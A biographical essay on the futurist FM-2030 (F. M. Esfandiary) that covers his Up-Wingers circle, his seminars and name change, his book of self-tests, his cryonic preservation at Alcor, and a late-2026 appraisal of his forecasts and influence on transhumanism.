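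There is much more evidence of the first role than of the second. According to Tiven, the Up-Wingers went on holiday together and held festivals of the future at Will Rogers State Park in Los Angeles, one of which promised several androids among the guests. Neither he nor Bell and Taillandier name any project the group launched. It seems to have been mainly a social circle for people who enjoyed Esfandiary's ideas. He later reused its name for his consulting company.

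The books also had some well-known readers. Alvin Toffler, whose bestseller *Future Shock* came out the same year as *Optimism One*, welcomed *Up-Wingers* in 1973 as the "exhilarating voice" of a new consciousness and "a new, non-petty politics". Toffler was a friend, and he praised the book for its spirit. In 1989 he told the Los Angeles Times that FM-2030 was "truly a visionary", but added that one need not agree with everything he said to find it refreshing. Timothy Leary, the psychologist who campaigned for psychedelic drugs, quoted *Up-Wingers* in a 1977 book to support his own predictions of immortality.

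The blurb for FM-2030's *Are You a Transhuman?* quotes a comment on *Up-Wingers* from *The Futurist*, which called him one of the first thinkers in history to campaign for humanity "as a universal species". *The Futurist* was the magazine of the World Future Society, which had cooperated in his New School courses.

Tiven is much less admiring. He points out that this was the decade of Vietnam, Watergate and the energy crisis, and that the Up-Wingers behaved as if the future would make all of it irrelevant. In his view, they became cheerleaders for the social by-products of the "military-industrial complex", the alliance of armed forces and arms manufacturers that President Eisenhower had warned about in 1961. He writes that they spent their spare money preparing for abundance by pretending it had already arrived.

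Tiven is right about where much of the technology came from. The American military had paid for much of the early work on computers, rockets and nuclear power, and Esfandiary celebrated the results without asking much about who would control them. But he wanted these inventions put to civilian use, in poor countries as well as in Los Angeles. He also didn't see large institutions as his allies. According to the library's biography, by 1979 he was determined to show that governments, churches and "industrial complexes" could not stop the new values of the post-industrial age.

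The energy crisis did not change his mind about abundance. In July 1979, while American drivers were queuing for petrol, the *New York Times* profiled him under the headline "Among Futurists: A Prophet of Boom". Bell and Taillandier report that he expected solar energy to bring "an age of limitless abundance" in which no one would need to use less.

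## The name FM-2030, consulting and the last books, 1979–2000

In 1979, Esfandiary began a seminar called "Major Transformations: The Next 20 Years" at UCLA Extension, which offered short courses for adults. According to SNAC, the seminar ran until 1991. He later moved to Miami and lectured for Florida International University. Nearly twenty years after the seminar began, Miami New Times' *His Name Is FM-2030* announced five talks at the university's Wolfsonian museum, on subjects from cloning to space colonies, under the title "Liftoff to an Extraordinary Age: The Next 20 Years".

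### Seminars and clients

Esfandiary's teaching included commentary on social statistics. *FM*, a tribute by Nichols, who met him in 1977, quotes a talk about single life that he gave at UCLA on 11 February 1985. He told the students that half to two-thirds of marriages broke down, that the country had 55 million single adults and that its fertility rate, at 1.8, was the lowest in its history. He said people were living in a new social environment without "any training or preparation to deal with it", and his courses offered that training.

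The figures were rough. American fertility had been slightly lower in the mid-1970s, and two-thirds was a high estimate for divorce. But he was right about the direction. Americans now marry even later, and the fertility rate has fallen to about 1.6.

From 1981 he also gave seminars for companies, professional bodies and government agencies. The New York Public Library lists the aircraft maker Lockheed, the University of California's plastic surgery department, the American Institute of Architects, and associations of planners, accountants and group psychotherapists. It also holds correspondence from his consulting for the California Department of Justice and the Florida Department of Law Enforcement. Miami New Times adds the department-store chain J. C. Penney.

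These workshops dealt with long-range planning and the post-industrial economy. The library has comments from people who attended, but no published account quotes them, so it is hard to tell what attendees such as accountants and police officials learned. FM-2030 expected several of his clients' institutions to disappear. He told Miami New Times that the future would be "exceedingly nonviolent", with less need for police, and he thought corporations and elected governments would become extinct.

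He ran the business as Up-Wingers Inc., which offered "multi-track planning for the Future". According to Tiven in Bidoun, it held seminars for chief executives and advised Hollywood productions on how the future should look. Schnall described Up-Wingers, Inc. as a nonprofit corporation that he and friends had founded in the 1970s. She was a lawyer and knew him well, so she was probably right about the original organization. He may have later used the same name for a separate company.

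### The change of name

Esfandiary took about five years to change his name. Tiven found that by 1983 he was clipping articles about the legal and social difficulties of doing so. He thought people would use names that combined letters and numbers in the future, and he collected examples, including the bands U2 and UB40, the Colombian guerrilla group M-19, the astronomical object Cygnus X-1 and the Soviet train ER-200.

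Other clippings were about individuals. The singer Cat Stevens had become Yusuf Islam. Frederick Koch, apparently tired of people mispronouncing his surname, had changed it to Coke-Is-It, and he kept the name despite protests from the Coca-Cola Company.

In his notebooks, Esfandiary tried out the names FM_84, FM 500, FM X1, FM + 1, FM Positive, FM 2020, FM 2050 and FM 2121. He settled on FM-2030 in about 1985 and filed the legal papers in 1988.

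He gave his reasons in the notebooks. "I do not believe in the family," he wrote. "Why then a family name?" He added that he had no nationality and so no use for a national name. He later told Miami New Times that ordinary names evoke ancestry, religion and ethnicity, and that he wanted one that evoked the future. These reasons were consistent with his books, but he did legally have a nationality, and his papers include the immigration forms from his naturalisation as an American citizen.

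Tiven also suspects a commercial motive. Esfandiary was planning new projects and wanted publishers to reprint his 1970s books, and a memorable name would help with both.

He chose the number because, as he wrote on a legal pad, "2030 will be a magical time". He would also turn 100 that year, so anyone who guessed the connection could work out his age, which he refused to tell reporters. The centenary may have been a secondary reason, since he had also considered 2020, 2050 and 2121.

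His explanations of "FM" varied. In a mock interview in his notebooks, he said it stood for "Optimism and Immortality" and, when asked how, replied that he "was never a good speller". He told Miami New Times that it meant Future Man or Future Marvel. He had already published under those initials for decades, so he probably kept them and found meanings for them later.

Some accounts date the name change to 1970, and Cannon (2020), in *What Happens When FM-2030 Is Resurrected?*, puts it in the 1970s. The notebooks rule this out, and in January 1989 the Los Angeles Times still called the change recent. The mistake probably arose because later readers found *Optimism One* (1970) and its successors listed under FM-2030, although the original covers carried the name F. M. Esfandiary.

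His friends' memories may have added to the confusion. Schnall recalled that he changed his name at least three times while she knew him, and O'Neill first knew him as Fereidoun. He may have gone by "FM" in private long before he made it official.

### *Are You a Transhuman?*

*Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) was the only new book he published under the name FM-2030. The 226-page paperback contains 25 self-tests, with essays explaining the answers and some mental exercises. He had noticed in his classes that people loved testing themselves, and he called the book an "interactive tract".

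The tests are supposed to measure how fast the reader is growing, by which he meant how readily they adapt to a changing world. They cover social, economic, medical, political, religious and technological attitudes, and he rated people's growth as slow, moderate or rapid. He thought the average American would rate as slow. He warned that people who ignored new technology would be ineffective at work and in their personal relationships.

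For example, in the opening test, "How Updated Is Your Vocabulary?", the reader chooses between older and newer expressions, and FM-2030 then explains which is better and why.

| Outdated expression | FM-2030's replacement |
|---|---|
| Broken home | Single-parent home |
| Test-tube baby | In vitro fertilised baby |
| Masses | People |
| Foreigner | Visitor from another country |
| Far East | East Asia |
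| Third World | Developing regions |

He called the phrase "Far East" a leftover from colonial times and asked what the region was supposed to be far from. He argued that "Third World" divided countries into progressive and backward camps when poverty existed everywhere. He anticipated later usage, since most careful writers now avoid both terms.

The scoring is a problem because a person can say "East Asia" and still be unable to cope with a new job or machine. Another test rated people on their humanity, which FM-2030 considered the basis of religion, and gave indifference to violence a score near zero. During a radio interview, a caller who described himself as very religious admitted that he ate meat, hunted, watched violent sports and favoured the death penalty. FM-2030 thought this inconsistent, but that is a moral judgement and has little to do with how quickly someone adapts.

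As evidence that the tests worked, FM-2030 said that his students usually did poorly at first and improved when they retook them. But the tests mainly measure agreement with him, and the students would have improved anyway because by then he had told them the answers he wanted.

### Transhumans, new bodies and machines

The title reflects an ambiguity in how he used "transhuman". In principle, a transhuman was changing biologically on the way to becoming a "posthuman", who would no longer be wholly biological. But in 1989 almost none of his readers had altered their bodies much, so he tested their habits and opinions, and readers could apparently score as transhuman on that basis.

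He didn't think his own transition was complete. Vita-More remembered him saying that he was still confined to a biological body and had "some of the wiring of an early human".

According to Miami New Times, the book predicts that people will download their minds to computers and replace their old bodies with new ones. He disliked calling such things artificial. He argued that an aluminium implant was natural because aluminium comes from nature and the implant lets a person keep moving or living. By that definition everything is natural, including the ageing and death he wanted to abolish, so the argument answers the objection that implants are unnatural without showing why anyone should want them.

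Downloading a mind into a computer would avoid the ageing of the brain, which his earlier plan to transplant brains would not. But the mind in the computer might be a copy rather than the same person, in which case the original would still die. The filmmaker Johnny Boston, who had known him since childhood, recalled that FM-2030 believed a person's essence was in the brain, not in a soul. That belief doesn't settle whether a computer running the same patterns would be the same person, and none of the published accounts quotes him on the question.

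They also don't quote him on the dangers of intelligent machines. The nearest evidence is in *Why I wanted to Reawaken FM-2030's Vision of the Future* (Boston, 2020). Boston writes that FM-2030 loved films but disliked how they nearly always made the future dystopian, especially when technology was involved, and that he urged Boston and others to find new stories. His complaint was about storytelling and doesn't address whether intelligent machines might be dangerous.

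Others were already discussing the risk. In spring 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published a much-discussed warning about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Tiven points out that even the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who shared much of FM-2030's optimism, put the odds of a humane outcome at about fifty-fifty.

### The unfinished books

FM-2030 left at least three unpublished manuscripts: "Guide to the Post-Industrial Age", "Abundance and Immortality: The Post Industrial World 2000-2040" and "Countdown to Immortality". He prepared them by pasting press clippings into notebooks and adding comments. His research files also cover a "lifesuit", experimental clothing that would use the latest technology. Tiven describes such suits as protection against accidental death, which would be the main danger for people who no longer aged.

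In February 2000 he wrote a note about his current work for a book by Vita-More, and Alcor's *Cryonics* (2000) reprinted the note. He thought his writing of the 1960s and 1970s had been "premature" because people had no framework for it. Now, he wrote, they wanted to know what would replace the nuclear family, schools, hospitals, capitalism and elected government, and he was preparing "a specific agenda". Such an agenda would have answered the old complaint that he never explained how his society would work.

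He also planned detailed profiles of transhumans and posthumans. One of the questions he still meant to answer was "who are transhumans?", although he had published a book of tests for them eleven years earlier.

### Death and storage at Alcor

FM-2030 had urged cryonics on his friends for decades, mostly without success. Fred Chamberlain, then president of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a cryonics organisation in Scottsdale, Arizona, described a gathering in autumn 1997 where guests questioned the price and wanted more assurance that cryonics would work. FM-2030 threw up his hands and said they had heard the case in that same room thirty years earlier. "And you are still not signed up!" he told them.

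He died of pancreatic cancer in New York on 8 July 2000, aged 69, while working on "Countdown to Immortality". Vita-More wrote that, as far as most people knew, he had not realised his illness was terminal and so never discussed the details of his preservation with his friends in cryonics.

Alcor had no team standing by. According to Van Sickle (2000), in *Re: CRYONICS: FM-2030's suspension*, FM-2030's heart stopped without warning, emergency doctors, police and coroners became involved, and poor airline connections added to the delay. Surgery in Scottsdale began 30 hours after his heart stopped.

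According to Alcor, its surgeons gave FM-2030 glycerol, the antifreeze they already used, because the new vitrification compounds "were not yet ready to use". Vitrification means filling tissue with so much antifreeze, and cooling it so quickly, that the water in it hardens into a glass instead of forming ice crystals. Alcor's account contradicts Tiven, who writes that Alcor "promptly vitrified" him, and other accounts that call him its first vitrified patient.

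The mistake is understandable, because the surgeons did use a new technique on him that had been developed for vitrification. They pumped the antifreeze directly into the vessels leading to the brain. Chamberlain called him the "pioneer" of this surgery, in an issue whose main article was headed "Vitrification Arrives".

The confusion had begun within days of his death. Alcor's press release of 11 July 2000 mentioned the new surgical techniques. In *CRYONICS: FM-2030's suspension*, Williams (2000) told a mailing list that Alcor had apparently used its "recent breakthrough in protocol". Van Sickle corrected him the next day. By early 2001, Alcor's *Cryonics* (2001) was reporting that the organisation had used the new compounds on its two most recent "neuropatients", people whose head or brain alone is preserved.

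Alcor's list of patients marks FM-2030 as "Neuro" too. It therefore stores his head, and not his whole body as several accounts suggest.

Farsight writes that Alcor is due to revive him in 2030, but Alcor's account mentions no such date. Smithsonian Magazine's *200 Frozen Heads and Bodies Await Revival at This Arizona Cryonics Facility* points out that no cryonics organisation knows how to revive anyone. The neuroscientist Michael Hendricks, quoted in Inside Science, calls revival "an abjectly false hope".

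According to Alcor's own magazine, brain tissue frozen by the method its surgeons used on him could not be recovered with existing technology, because of ice damage and the toxicity of concentrated glycerol. Any revival would depend on future machines that could repair the brain molecule by molecule, and on whether enough of its structure had survived the 30-hour delay.

Cryonics has since improved storage more than the prospects of revival. In September 2026, Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* (2026) announced a demonstration of a system for storing whole vitrified bodies at about −140°C, to avoid the cracks that can form during cooling to −196°C. Alcor had already cooled FM-2030 to −196°C.

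### His forecasts in late 2026

When FM-2030 died, the press credited him with several predictions. The San Jose Mercury News, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Futurist enters biostasis*, noted that his "teleshopping" and "tele-education" had become ordinary internet activities. National Public Radio dated his teleshopping forecast to 1980, according to Morrow's *NPR offers sympathetic story about FM-2030* (2000), but he had already described the idea in *Telespheres* in 1977.

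| Forecast | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping from a distance | 1977 | Routine, but only about a sixth of American retail sales |
| Medicine from a distance | 1977 | Common for consultations; hospitals remain |
| Correcting genetic flaws | 1977 | Possible for a few diseases |
| Conception outside the body | 1973 | More than ten million births since 1978 |
| Pregnancy outside the body | 1973 | Still experimental |
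| People no longer naming a nationality | 1970, for the 21st century | The UN has 193 member states, up from 127 in 1970 |
| Agelessness | By 2030 | No treatment stops human ageing |

His best forecasts extended work already under way. Scientists had fertilised human eggs in the laboratory by 1969, and a Boston hospital was examining patients by television link in 1968. Many people found such experiments absurd or offensive, and he deserves credit for seeing that they would become everyday services.

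He did much worse when he predicted that people would give up existing institutions. He expected teleducation to replace schools and the old centralised cities to turn into museums. The technology arrived, but people mostly added it to their existing schools and cities. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is the clearest example. He told Miami New Times that people would come to regard conventional reproduction as "very haphazard", but couples generally use IVF to have the kind of family he wanted to abolish.

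His forecast of immortality became more cautious with time. In a lecture called "The Longevity Revolution of the 1980s", he said that anyone still around in fifty years had "an absolute guarantee" of living forever. The Singularity Weblog quotes him as saying on Larry King's television programme in 1989 that people alive in 2030 had "an excellent chance" of it. By the time of the Miami interview, he called it "a very good chance".

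He also told King that anyone alive in 2010 would very probably be alive in 2030. Most adults under 60 in 2010 could expect that without any new medicine. His more important claim, that nobody would need to age by 2030, is almost certainly wrong. American life expectancy has risen from about 75 in 1989 to about 79, and the three years left before 2030 are too few to test whether a treatment had stopped people ageing.

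### His influence after 2000

FM-2030's influence on transhumanism came largely through people who knew him. The most important was Vita-More, his partner for many years and later a colleague, who became one of the movement's best-known writers and organisers. She married the philosopher Max More, another leading transhumanist, and the three remained friends. The day after FM-2030 died, Vita-More (2000) introduced him in *FM-2030 Undergoing Cryonic Suspension* as a "pioneering transhumanist". She also credited him with spreading the word "transhuman".

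Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, notes that some people call FM-2030 the "father" of modern transhumanism. This is too generous if it means he invented the main ideas. Reviewing *Up-Wingers* for Alcor's magazine, Mike Perry thought its case for abolishing death could have come from Robert Ettinger, whose book *The Prospect of Immortality* had introduced cryonics in the 1960s.

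Perry found FM-2030's social programme more distinctive, calling it "a kind of exalted socialism" that was controversial even among people who wanted to live forever. The programme has had fewer followers. Cannon shares his hopes for long life and abundance but rejects his view that ancestry, nationality and religion are generally oppressive.

Boston's film *2030*, released in February 2020, introduced FM-2030 to a new audience. It combines photographs, recordings and interviews, including one with Kurzweil, with a fictional story in which FM-2030 is about to return to life. Boston thought his friend would have been uneasy with a conventional biography. He accepts the criticism that FM-2030's ideas were a product of the 1960s and 1970s, but values him for questioning the whole of society when others wanted only longer lives and better gadgets.

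His political vocabulary has also come back into use. From the early 2010s, the sociologist Steve Fuller argued that a divide between "up-wingers" and "down-wingers" would replace the one between left and right. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used the same terms in *The Conservative Futurist* (2023) to distinguish people who welcome growth and new technology from those who fear them.

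Pethokoukis wants faster progress within a market economy, and he does not propose to abolish the family or the nation. His title would have puzzled FM-2030, who counted conservatives among the "down" in *Up-Wingers*.
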